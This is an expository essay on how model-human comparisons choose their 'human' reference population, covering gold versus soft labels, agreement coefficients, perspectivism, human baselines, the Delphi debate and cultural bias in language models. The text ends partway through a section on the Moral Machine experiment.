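# Human disagreement and the choice of reference population in model-human comparisons

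## Background: how "human" came to mean one answer per item

Evaluations of AI models often report that a model matches, beats or agrees with people. Most of these comparisons use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or examples (the items), each with one answer that counts as correct. Suppose one item is an online comment that six of ten readers find offensive. The benchmark's makers will usually label it "offensive" and leave out the count. A model then earns a full point for answering "offensive" and nothing for answering "not offensive", although the other four readers gave that answer. If a developer later reports that its model agrees with "humans" 90% of the time, that figure measures agreement with the recorded answers, which leave out the view of those four readers.

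### From ten opinions to one label

A person who judges an item is a rater, and the judgement is a label. The single answer that a benchmark treats as correct is the gold label (many papers write "ground truth"), and the usual way to get one from several raters is a majority vote. Dataset makers can also keep a soft label, which records the share of raters who chose each answer. If six of ten raters call a comment offensive, its soft label is 0.6 for "offensive" and 0.4 for "not offensive". Disaggregated labels are the individual answers, stored separately for each rater. The soft label can be computed from the disaggregated labels, and the majority-vote gold label from the soft label, but neither step can be reversed. For example, the soft label doesn't show whether the four dissenters came from one country, or whether the same four dissented on the next comment.

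Some datasets keep every rater's label. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) describes one in which three groups of raters labeled the same 25,500 comments, with five raters from each group per comment, for a total of 382,500 labels.

The more common procedure is visible in Civil Comments, an archive of reader comments from news sites. Hugging Face's *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* documents the version used in a public competition, which has about 1.8 million training comments, each with a toxicity score between 0 and 1. The competition's target was whether the score reached 0.5, and researchers still use this cutoff. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, count a comment as toxic when at least half of its raters call it toxic or very toxic. They describe this as a majority vote, but a two-two tie is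 enough for the 66% of comments that have four raters. Raters could also answer "hard to say", and this rule counts that answer as not toxic.

*Towards non-toxic landscapes* (2019) used a different rule from Civil Comments for a set of Wikipedia comments with about ten raters each. It left out neutral votes and counted a comment as toxic if more raters called it toxic than healthy and at least three called it toxic. A comment with three "toxic" votes, two "healthy" and five neutral is toxic under this rule but harmless under the Civil Comments rule.

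### Agreement beyond chance

Dataset makers who reduce many labels to one usually publish a figure to show that their raters agreed well enough to justify it. The raw percentage of agreement is a poor figure for this purpose, because two people who labelled at random would also agree some of the time. An agreement coefficient corrects for that. The best known is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960:

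kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept the same overall rate of "offensive" answers but assigned them to comments at random. If each rater calls half the comments offensive, they would both say "offensive" on 25% of comments and both say "not offensive" on another 25%, for a chance agreement of 50%. If each calls only 10% offensive, chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82%.

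| Per 100 comments | Each rater calls 50 offensive | Each rater calls 10 offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "offensive" | 40 | 5 |
| Only one says "offensive" | 20 | 10 |
| Neither says "offensive" | 40 | 85 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The pair with the higher raw agreement has the lower kappa, which is reasonable because when offensive comments are rare, most of the agreement concerns comments that hardly anyone would object to. One rater in this pair flags ten comments, and the other flags only five of them. However, the correction also makes kappa depend on how common each answer is, so two datasets with different mixtures of comments can have different kappas even if their raters are equally careful.

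Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the idea to larger panels. *STEMTOX* (2025), a dataset of toxic memes, is a typical recent example. It used three raters per item, took the majority vote as the label, and reported a Fleiss' kappa of 0.753 as validation of the labels' quality. That kappa shows that the raters were consistent with one another, but there were only twelve of them, selected from twenty-five recruits, and no agreement coefficient can show whether other people would have labelled the memes the same way.

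Even at a value of that size, members of the panel can disagree with the majority. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) cites a study in which 13 experts diagnosed 427 radiological images. Alpha was 0.76, yet no radiologist agreed with the majority on more than 89% of the cases. In an emotion recognition study with an alpha of 0.44, raters on average agreed with the majority less than half the time.

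### How the single answer became normal, and who objected

The gold label began as a practical convenience. *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021), a survey of language processing and computer vision, describes how labelling changed as datasets grew. When a collection was small, one expert could label everything. Larger projects hired several experts, collected two or three labels per item and had someone settle the differences. Crowdsourcing, in which many online workers each do a small part for little pay, then made labelling faster and far cheaper. Throughout, most projects assumed that each item has one right answer and treated differences between raters as noise.

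In many projects nobody could have noticed a difference anyway. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, reported that often more than 90% of a dataset's items had only one rater, with a small remainder set aside to measure agreement. Their article attacked seven "myths" of human annotation:

- every item has one correct interpretation;
- disagreement is bad;
- more detailed guidelines help;
- one rater per item is enough;
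- experts give better labels;
- all items are equally good examples;
- labels stay valid forever.

Most of their evidence came from medical sentences in which raters named the relation between two terms. For one sentence linking a contrast agent to a disease, raters split between "cause" and "side effect", both reasonable readings. Disagreement also reflected how clearly a sentence expressed the relation. Raters agreed completely on a plain statement that antibiotics are the first treatment for typhus, but split over a sentence about DDT and a wartime shortage of antibiotics, which only hints that antibiotics treat the disease.

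Their most telling example against detailed guidelines is a 2002 labelling manual that told raters to treat geographic relations as static. Raters therefore had to record that Monica Lewinsky was located in the capital, based on a sentence about her leaving it. A rule like that raises the agreement coefficient while making the label worse.

Aroyo and Welty proposed keeping the whole pattern of answers to each sentence, an early form of soft label. They also held that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative, but their examples do not support a claim that strong, because a vague sentence about typhus does not change the facts about typhus. Their method still marked workers as low quality if they kept disagreeing with the crowd and with nearly every other worker.

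Uma and colleagues showed that raters disagree even on tasks that look objective. Raters differ over whether "stone" in "stone lion" is a noun or an adjective. One photograph in a widely used image collection has the gold label "street", although every rater chose "inside city". But Uma and colleagues also report that in a large corpus about what pronouns and similar expressions refer to, 64.3% of the items drew some disagreement while only about 9% were ambiguous, so not every difference should be read as a point of view.

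The field still had no common name for the differences worth keeping until Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, called them "human label variation". The term covers plausible differences between raters' labels, as distinct from errors such as slips of attention. Plank preferred "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the two views cannot both hold. In Plank's account, a gold label makes sense where people largely agree, as on whether an image contains a bird or what the capital of Italy is, but often makes no sense for a question like "Is this comment toxic?" Yet people can disagree even about birds. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, cite work on image classification in which people disagreed over whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird". It seems better to ask how much raters vary on a given set of items than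 to sort tasks into objective and subjective beforehand.

Perspectivism turned these objections into a research programme. In *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021) pointed out that evaluation in language processing largely relies on a single ground truth, with exceptions such as machine translation. Cabitza and colleagues, whose paper first circulated in September 2021, distinguished a weak and a strong form of perspectivism. Researchers who follow the weak form collect many labels per item but may still combine them into one at the end, while those who follow the strong form keep all the labels when they train or test a model.

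Later papers define the terms differently. The glossary in *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024) defines weak perspectivism as collecting and analysing disaggregated labels, and strong perspectivism as also using them to train or test models. In *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a paper on political images, the difference is philosophical, with the weak form assuming that a correct answer exists and the strong form that several valid answers coexist. The glossary's version is the most useful for judging a benchmark, since anyone can check which labels its makers kept and how they used them. Under the 2023 definition, labelling counts as weakly perspectivist even when experts meet to discuss their views and settle on one label.

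Researchers' practice has changed less than their vocabulary. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, review more than 110 works and find a shift from treating disagreement as noise to treating it as something a model should predict. But Plank had noticed that most papers proposing new methods for learning from varied labels still tested the results against gold labels, and Fleisig and colleagues made the same criticism two years later. They argue that this is partly because a model typically produces a single output, and researchers have few ways to grade it other than by comparing it with the majority's answer. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, review 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 and still call the single truth the prevailing paradigm. They selected papers that discuss annotation at some length and read them for themes, so their review is better at explaining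 how the practice persists than at measuring how common it is.

### Three comparisons that share the word "human"

The harm in using a single answer per item depends on the claim being made. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish "human-level" performance, which means equal or better accuracy, from "human-like" behaviour, which includes people's errors and hesitations. The claim in the offensive comment example, that a model agrees with people's judgements, falls between the two.

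**Performance on tasks with a right answer.** Some tasks have a right answer regardless of what people think, such as judging whether a proof is valid. When people disagree on such a task, at least one of them is wrong. Their disagreement does little harm to the comparison with a model unless the question is ambiguous or the answer key is mistaken. Differences in skill, effort and working conditions matter much more, because they determine the human score that the model has to beat. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argued that claims of superhuman performance on language benchmarks lacked adequate grounds, partly because of how researchers had measured human performance, and asked evaluators to train and motivate their human participants properly.

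Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since measured the problem for questions about images. In *HumanVQA*, they tested 20 models and 153 people, and varied how the people saw the images. On the same items, 13 of the models beat people who saw each image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, but only six beat people who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. They also audited 101 benchmark reports, of which 52 gave no human score and only one stated a time limit for the people it tested.

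**Agreement with people's judgements.** The only answer key for offensiveness, humour or moral permissibility is what people say, so the raters supply it. The reference population is the group whose judgements the model should match, and the rater pool is the set of people the researchers actually recruited. Real differences of view cause the most trouble in this comparison, because a different pool can produce a different key and change the model's score even when its answers stay the same. Raters' mistakes also matter, but mainly because they add noise to the key.

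Ying and colleagues tested how well benchmarks' gold labels match people's answers. They gave 117 online participants 30 items from each of nine benchmarks on topics such as social reasoning, irony and morality, all with a single gold label per item. On average, the participants' answers matched the gold label 69.7% of the time, so a model with a perfect score on those items would have disagreed with these people about three times in ten. On one benchmark, which asks whether a remark is supportive, the match was 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Participants answered on a sliding scale, which the researchers converted into matches and mismatches, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The disagreement is still hard to attribute to the conversion alone. For example, participants gave one remark an average of 69 out of 100 for supportiveness, but its gold label is "unsupportive".

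When the goal is for a model to resemble people's behaviour, it should reproduce human mistakes too, since a model that never errs where people err does not behave like them. Kang and colleagues compared which questions models and people got wrong. Models that process the image and the question separately tended to fail on the same items as people who had only glimpsed the picture, but the overlap was about what their accuracy alone would predict. Models that read the image and question together made errors more like those of people who took their time. So even when the goal is resemblance, the answer depends on which people the models are compared with and what the researchers allowed those people to do.

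Averaging people's answers makes a model-human comparison misleading when it hides why they disagreed. Ying and colleagues give the example of The Dress, a photograph of a garment whose colours viewers disagreed about. Each viewer is quite sure of the colours, but the pooled answers look like uncertainty. People's answers can also vary because a question is confusingly worded, and a model that reproduced that variation would have matched a flaw in the test. Even when the question is sound, a single gold label penalises a model for reproducing human disagreement. A model that imitated the ten readers of the offensive comment would answer "offensive" in about six runs out of ten, and a benchmark with one gold label would mark the other four wrong.

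## Deciding whose judgements should count

Suppose the ten readers of the offensive comment all subscribe to the news site that published it. Whether they are the right people to ask depends on what the site wants its model to do. If the model has to predict which comments subscribers will complain about, they are. If the site wants to protect the people whom comments insult, it needs those people's judgements, and many of them may never have read the site. If the model has to enforce a written policy, the best judges are probably moderators who know that policy.

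Researchers should therefore decide the purpose of a comparison before they choose a reference population, rather than recruiting whoever is easy to reach and calling their judgements "human".

### Five possible reference populations

A sample of the general public suits claims about people at large, for example that a chatbot's moral views resemble those of American adults. Nobody hand-picks the judges, which matters for a system that a government runs on everyone's behalf. But most members of the public have no stake in most systems and know little about them, and small groups have little effect on the overall result. If a comment insults a minority that makes up 1% of the country, a sample of 1,000 people will contain about ten of its members. Even if all ten object, they can only change the majority answer when everyone else is almost evenly split. Researchers also need to specify which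 country's public they mean, because judgements differ between countries.

The system's users are a natural choice when the aim is to build something helpful to them, and developers can reach them at little expense. However, this group excludes people who disliked the product and left. Users may also want things that harm others. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cruel message about a colleague will give a high rating to a reply that provides one.

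In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should measure how well people do when they work with an AI system, instead of only comparing the system with people who work alone. They would keep standalone tests for basic screening and save tests with real participants for systems close to release. The choice of participants still matters in these tests. They cite a study of creative work in which feedback from a language model brought non-experts' content closer to expert quality, while experts who let the model do the main writing did worse.

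People who stand to lose something from the system's decisions have a strong claim to a say. They include loan applicants, patients whom a model sorts by urgency and, on the news site, the people whom the comments are about. They may know of harms that others would miss. But their stake also gives them a reason to answer in their own favour, and affected groups can want opposite things, since a comment's author may want it kept up while its target wants it deleted. Before release, developers may not know whom the system will affect.

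Trained experts are the obvious choice where knowledge decides the answer, as in medical diagnosis. Their training gives them less authority over questions of value. A doctor knows better than a patient what a treatment will do, but not whether an extra year of life is worth the side effects. (How far experts and laypeople actually differ is a matter for a later section.)

The word "expert" can also cover people with different levels of training. *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026) compares models with 300 senior medical students in Shandong, China, who had completed formal training in psychiatry but were not yet licensed to practise. Six students answered each of 1,737 questions. The students were at a similar stage of their education, so the meaning of their average score is fairly clear, and the paper accurately calls it a "medical-student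 reference". Scoring above that reference does not show that a model outperforms practising psychiatrists.

The last option is to ask people who judge under better conditions than usual, with more time, information or pay. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of AI systems' judgement in experimental research, recruited 24 people with directly relevant experience and paid each one to study the field for 4 to 16 hours and write a short literature review before starting on the task. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline, the score against which models are compared. Beating this baseline is therefore harder than beating a typical well-prepared specialist.

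Testing conditions can greatly change a human score. The published human accuracy on V*, a benchmark that often depends on small details in large images, is 98.95%. Kang and colleagues tested people on 96 of its questions with the images at a fixed size on screen. Even in the most favourable viewing condition, accuracy was only 60.6%, where chance was 50%. The comparison is rough because the published score covers all the questions in their original format. Still, some of the details may have been too small to see without zooming in.

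Better conditions nearly always improve judgements on factual questions like these, but on questions of value, somebody has to decide what counts as better. Briefing raters on the effects of online abuse would probably make them stricter about comments, and briefing them on censorship more lenient. Careful preparation also makes people less like the hurried readers whose complaints the news site may want to predict.

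### Description and standard

Once researchers have chosen a population, they can use its judgements as a description of what those people think or as a standard for what is correct. The data and even the score may be the same in both cases, but a mismatch between the model and the population should be interpreted differently. A model meant to predict subscribers' reactions is wrong if it labels as harmless a comment that most subscribers find offensive. But if the model is meant to give good moral advice and disagrees with most subscribers, either could be mistaken.

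Using people's answers as a standard requires a reason to defer to them, and one possible reason is that the crowd is reliable. In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) recall a contest that Francis Galton described in 1907, in which people guessed the weight of an ox and their mean guess was very close. Galton could check the crowd's accuracy because somebody had weighed the ox. Talat and colleagues call it a category error to treat morality as the same sort of question, since it has no single answer that anyone could verify.

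Their counterexample is prejudice against Roma people, which most people hold in some parts of Europe. A model that reproduced this prejudice would describe those majorities accurately but would be a terrible guide to how to treat Roma people. The example works even for a reader who thinks moral questions have right answers, because it requires only that a majority can be wrong.

In other cases, we should defer to people because they have the authority to decide. A club's members can set its dress code by vote, and there is no further fact for them to get wrong. Offensive comments involve a bit of both. Whether a comment offends its readers is up to them, but whether the site should delete it also depends on the author's interests and the site's rules.

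### What a realist, a relativist and a pluralist infer from disagreement

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, give the example of lying to protect a loved one's feelings, where a norm against lying conflicts with a norm against hurting people. Suppose 60% of raters say that such a lie is acceptable. The conclusions we can draw from that split depend partly on what kind of thing a moral claim is, which is a question in metaethics.

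A moral realist holds that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If this is such a case and the raters all had the same situation in mind, at least one side is mistaken. The 60% is then evidence about the right answer, and its quality depends on the raters. If each is more likely to be right than wrong and they judge independently, a majority among many raters is good evidence. If they share a prejudice, recruiting more people who share it only makes the wrong answer look better supported. A realist therefore has reason to look for informed raters with nothing to gain from the answer, and to be less confident where even they disagree. Critics of realism often argue that the extent of moral disagreement suggests there are no moral facts. Realists reply that people have also disagreed for centuries about questions that clearly had an answer, such as the age of the Earth.

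A relativist holds that moral claims are true or false only relative to a standard, usually that of a society. If the 60% comes from pooling two societies, perhaps nobody is mistaken, because the lie is acceptable by one society's standard and wrong by the other's. The pooled figure may then match no standard that anyone holds. A relativist would want a separate answer key for each society, and a claim that names the society. Someone would still have to choose a population, because every society has dissenters, and decide whether the majority, the law or tradition sets the society's standard. Disagreement does not prove relativism, since people would also disagree if moral questions had right answers that were hard to find.

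A value pluralist holds that there are several basic values, such as honesty and kindness, and no common scale for trading one off against another. Reasonable people can weigh them differently, so both answers about the lie may be defensible. A pluralist can still reject some answers. For example, a rater who thinks the loved one's feelings count for nothing has missed one of the values at stake. This view suggests that a benchmark should accept a range of answers and look at the reasons a model gives.

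*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that test the moral competence of language models. In 52, researchers compared the models' judgements with a reference standard, such as crowdworkers' labels or experts' opinions. Only 10 papers assessed whether a verdict fell within reasonable bounds. Snoswell and colleagues object that where reasonable people can disagree, there is often no single correct answer to use as the reference.

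A developer can avoid much of this dispute by only describing how people judged. Realists, relativists and pluralists can all accept that 60% of these raters found the lie acceptable. They disagree once the developer treats "acceptable" as the correct answer when scoring models.

### The Delphi debate

Delphi is an AI system that Jiang and colleagues built to predict moral judgements. It takes a short description of a situation and returns a verdict. For example, it labels "helping a friend" as good and "helping a friend spread fake news" as bad. The team trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements assembled from existing datasets. On examples Delphi had not seen, its verdicts matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4 when it was given no examples to imitate.

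The Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online in October 2021. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* recounts that the institute initially billed it as a "moral machine", and that visitors soon got it to give racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts. Within days the website had a disclaimer, and shortly afterwards visitors had to accept terms before asking anything.

Talat and colleagues criticised both how the Delphi project chose people and how it used their answers. The 2021 paper on Delphi repeatedly described the project as diverse but gave no demographic information about the team's own crowdworkers. Where such information existed for the source datasets, the raters were disproportionately white and North American. Talat and colleagues added that even good demographic records would be an imperfect guide to the diversity of people's moral views.

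Delphi's developers called it a model of descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe to be right. Talat and colleagues' main objection was that any system that responds to a situation with "it's wrong" is prescribing, whatever its developers intended. A more varied rater pool would not have met this objection. If the system is prescribing, diversity among raters becomes a problem, because a system that gives one verdict per situation has to override some of their conflicting judgements, while a description of a population can record them all.

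Talat and colleagues also objected that Delphi leaves no room for argument. Attitudes to slavery and homosexuality changed because people disputed what most of their contemporaries believed, whereas a model that learns from existing judgements favours current views. They call this "populism without democracy" because it appeals to the majority without letting anyone take part in a debate. It is also unclear who is responsible for a verdict, since the crowdworkers who supplied the judgements have no control over the new verdicts that the model produces from them.

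The 2025 journal version of the Delphi paper reads in part as a reply. Jiang and colleagues now describe Delphi as predicting the judgements of US participants, who they say were mainly educated, white crowdworkers, and they release the data without necessarily endorsing it. They still defend learning from examples instead of rules. They argue that abstract principles conflict in real situations, and that a large collection of other people's judgements leaves less room for the researchers' own values. The choice of crowd was surely one of their least neutral decisions, and they concede that their choices could not be entirely neutral.

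Jiang and colleagues draw philosophical support from John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that a philosopher could discover people's underlying values from patterns in their judgements about particular cases. They also accept that crowdworkers can share prejudices and that, as Rawls later argued, general principles must sometimes overrule common opinion. Philosophers call the mutual adjustment of principles and judgements reflective equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues say that their model, Delphi, supplies only the half that starts from people's judgements.

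The narrower description largely resolves the complaint about whose views Delphi represents. It also fits the results of *Does Moral Code have a Moral Code?* (2022), which gave Delphi standard morality questionnaires and found that it tended to mirror the moral principles associated with its raters' demographic groups. The appeal to Rawls is less convincing, because he wanted the judgements of informed, reasonable people with nothing to gain from the answer, a much more selective reference population than an online crowd.

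The complaint that Delphi is prescriptive still applies to what its users see, however carefully the paper describes the system, because "It's wrong" reads as a ruling rather than a prediction that most of these US crowdworkers would call it wrong. The 92.8% result is good evidence that Delphi can make such predictions about the kind of people who supplied its data.

### How weights can reverse the majority

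Naming the right people does not settle the answer if they belong to groups that disagree. Suppose a question goes to two populations, and 80% of people in X say yes but only 30% in Y do. The pooled share depends on how much weight each population gets:

pooled share = (weight of X × 80%) + (weight of Y × 30%), where the two weights add up to 1

| Weight of X to Y | Calculation | Pooled share saying yes | Majority answer |
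|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% | 70% | Yes |
| 1 to 1 | 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% | 55% | Yes |
| 1 to 4 | 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% | 40% | No |

The majority answer flips although nobody has changed their mind. The pooled share is exactly 50% when X has 40% of the weight. If the benchmark keeps only the majority answer, a model that answers yes gets full marks under the first two weightings and zero under the last.

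Each weighting of populations X and Y has a reasonable defence. Weighting X to Y four to one is right if X has four times as many people as Y and every person should count equally. Equal weights give each population the same say, as each state has one vote in the UN General Assembly. Weighting X to Y one to four makes sense if members of Y make up four fifths of the people the system will affect.

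Researchers who don't choose weights for different populations still weight them by how many people from each happened to sign up. They can change the weights later if they kept the individual labels and know which population each rater belongs to. With 80 raters from population X and 20 from population Y, counting each judgement from Y four times gives the populations equal weight. But 20 people then determine half of the result, so a few unusual raters in Y can change it substantially. Reporting each population's result separately avoids the choice of weights unless someone needs a single answer.

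### What benchmarks choose and what they disclose

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind are unusually explicit about which people AI systems should be compared with. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. They propose testing AI systems and people on ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. The human baseline would come from a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the United States. They want a broad sample of people who have the knowledge that real-world tasks require, which usually comes with adulthood and schooling. The people would get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system.

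This is a sensible population for a claim about general ability, though "representative" leaves open which country or countries the sample should represent. The education requirement also excludes a larger share of adults in poor countries than in rich ones.

Burnell and colleagues propose reporting the percentage of the sample that a system outperforms on each faculty, which preserves the spread of human ability that an average hides. These percentiles need careful reading when combined. They describe a system that scores above the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample, but far fewer than half of the people may score above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would (0.5¹⁰). Abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share would be higher, but the system would still be more consistently good than most of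 the sample. Burnell and colleagues caution that even a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample captures the full scope of human ability.

Percentile rankings also make sense only when a higher score means better performance, as on a memory test. A rater who finds more comments offensive than 90% of other people do is not a better judge of offensiveness.

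Most benchmark reports contain much less detail about people. Of the 101 reports that Kang and colleagues audited, 49 had a human baseline, and 47 of these gave a numerical score. Twenty-eight reports gave a human score without the number of people it was based on. Only one report, for V*, gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues point out that these gaps in documentation don't show that the original studies were careless. But readers still can't tell from such a report which people, working under which conditions, a model has matched.

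McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out a reporting standard that would fill many of these gaps. They wrote it for tests of whether AI models have dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, where an expert's score often serves as the threshold for concern. A developer that uses a human baseline should disclose:

- how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the testers recruited them, including anything likely to bias the sample;
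- the people's scores, with a measure of uncertainty;
- how the testers elicited the people's performance;
- any important differences between the people's test and the model's.

A developer without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and offer another point of comparison. STREAM concerns the quality of the reporting, not of the test, so a developer that recruits all its experts from one research group can still get full credit for describing its sample if it discloses this.

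Leaving out a comparison with human experts can change how a model's result looks. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with other Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved somewhat but not how capable it was. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

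Reed and colleagues note that even this comparison was not entirely like for like. On a test about solving problems in virology laboratories, the experts had to identify every correct option, while Gemini had to pick only one. The format makes a large difference to scores. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% on the easier version of that test and 44% on the harder one.

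## Comparing a model with people in different countries

Developers who report that a model answers like "humans" seldom say which country those people live in. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) argued that this omission matters because people in different countries differ in their values, moral judgements and even how they group everyday objects. No model can resemble all these people at once. Atari and colleagues suspected that language models mostly resemble people in WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) societies.

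The label became known through a 2010 paper about psychology, a field that had drawn conclusions about people in general from WEIRD samples. WEIRD people tend to be more individualistic, more trusting of strangers and less respectful of authority than most people in the world. Computing researchers rely on the same populations. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, cite counts showing that 73% of papers at a conference on human-computer interaction and 84% at one on fairness in computing focused on Western populations.

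### Distance from the United States

Atari and colleagues took their human answers from the World Values Survey, a survey of representative national samples conducted mostly face to face in people's homes. The wave they used covers 94,278 people in 65 nations, interviewed between 2017 and 2022 about subjects such as family, religion, trust and politics. They asked one of OpenAI's GPT models the same questions and collected 1,000 answers to each. After cleaning the data, they had 262 variables.

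For each nation, they then correlated its average answers with the model's answers across all the variables to measure how well the model reproduced that nation's pattern of opinion. Next, they correlated these results with each nation's cultural distance from the United States, a published measure available for 49 nations. The second correlation was −0.70, so the model's fit got worse as cultural distance grew. Distance from the United States accounts for about half of the variation in fit (0.70² = 0.49).

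A separate analysis grouped nations by how similar their answers were. The model was nearest to the United States and Uruguay, and farthest from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. It still did not match Americans closely, since it was an outlier among all the nations on two of the main patterns of variation in the survey.

Atari and colleagues also used two psychological tasks. In the first, a person sees three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and picks the two that belong together. People in WEIRD societies more often pair hair with beard, which belong to the same category, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo, which people use together. Of the 31 human populations compared, those in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland made choices closest to the model's. In the second task, the model listed ways "an average person" might complete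 the sentence "I am…". It mostly listed personal traits, as WEIRD people do when describing themselves, whereas people in many other societies would mention family and social roles.

The −0.70 correlation does not show which feature of WEIRD countries matters, because rich countries are often also Western and democratic. The model's fit was more closely related to national income per person (0.85) than to cultural distance. In *Whose Values Prevail?*, Qi, Papyshev and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the five features by entering them all in one regression, using GPT-3.5 Instruct's answers to 47 questions from the same survey. Wealth was the best predictor of fit, being Western came second, and the other three features had no clear effect of their own. Zhou and colleagues, who used five models and a measure based on rankings, found the closest link with democracy and a fairly weak one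 with wealth. Since these studies disagree about which feature matters most, the term WEIRD is more useful for warning about unrepresentative samples than for explaining a model's answers.

The usual explanation for why models fit WEIRD populations better is that they learn from text that WEIRD people wrote. Qi and colleagues tested this indirectly, because OpenAI does not publish its training data. The number of internet users in a country was unrelated to how well the model fit that country. Internet freedom explained part of the model's better fit to rich and Western countries, but not all of it.

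These figures all describe old models, so the −0.70 can't be assumed to hold for current ones. Later studies used different measures, so they do not form a trend, but some found a different problem, which is that models' answers vary too little from country to country. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for different countries were close together, near the middle of the scale on nearly every dimension, and far from the survey values. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, collected the morals that people drew from stories in 14 language-culture pairs. GPT-4o and Gemini wrote morals that resembled the human ones, and human evaluators preferred the models' morals. But the models' morals varied much less between languages and concentrated on a narrower set of widely shared values.

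### Comparing whole distributions of answers

Atari and colleagues' correlation relies on national averages, which can hide disagreement within a country. If half a country strongly agrees with a statement and the other half strongly disagrees, its average is the neutral midpoint. A model that always answers "neutral" would match that average perfectly, even though nobody in the country gave that answer.

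Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, compared the share of people who chose each answer, which amounts to a soft label for each country. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions, of which 2,203 come from the Pew Research Center's international surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. On the model's side, they recorded the probability it gave to each option. They scored each question as follows and averaged the scores over all questions:

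similarity = 1 − Jensen–Shannon distance

The Jensen–Shannon distance is calculated by averaging the two sets of shares, measuring how far each set is from that average, and taking the square root of the mean of the two results. In its usual form, the distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two sides have no answer in common.

One question was whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model, an assistant that Anthropic had trained, gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose it. If we count everyone else as choosing democracy, the model's similarity is about 0.55 for the United States and 0.22 for Russia, so it was much closer to Americans than to Russians but not close to either.

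Durmus and colleagues asked the questions in three ways:

- **As written.** The answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.
- **With a country named.** When the prompt asked how someone from a particular country would respond, the answers moved towards that country's.
- **In translation.** Putting the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the answers most similar to those of people who speak these languages. In Russian, the model still resembled Americans more than Russians.

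Asking a model to answer as someone from a particular country can produce stereotyped individual answers, even when the approach appears to work overall. Russians were divided on sex between unmarried adults. About 31% called it morally unacceptable, roughly the same share as among Americans, and 42.1% called it acceptable. When asked to answer as a Russian, the model gave "unacceptable" a probability of 73.9% and "acceptable" 0.5%. Its explanation mentioned traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity.

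Soft labels reveal this kind of failure, but they still combine everyone in a country into one population. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what a model should do when people within a country disagree. A later section covers whether such disagreement follows age, religion or region.

### The Moral Machine

The largest collection of moral judgements from different countries came from an online game. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) showed players a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and asked which of two groups it should spare. They recorded 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number, age, sex and social status of the people at risk.

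Awad and colleagues calculated how much each factor changed a character's chance of survival. For example, players were 49 percentage points more likely to spare the young than the old. Worldwide, the strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

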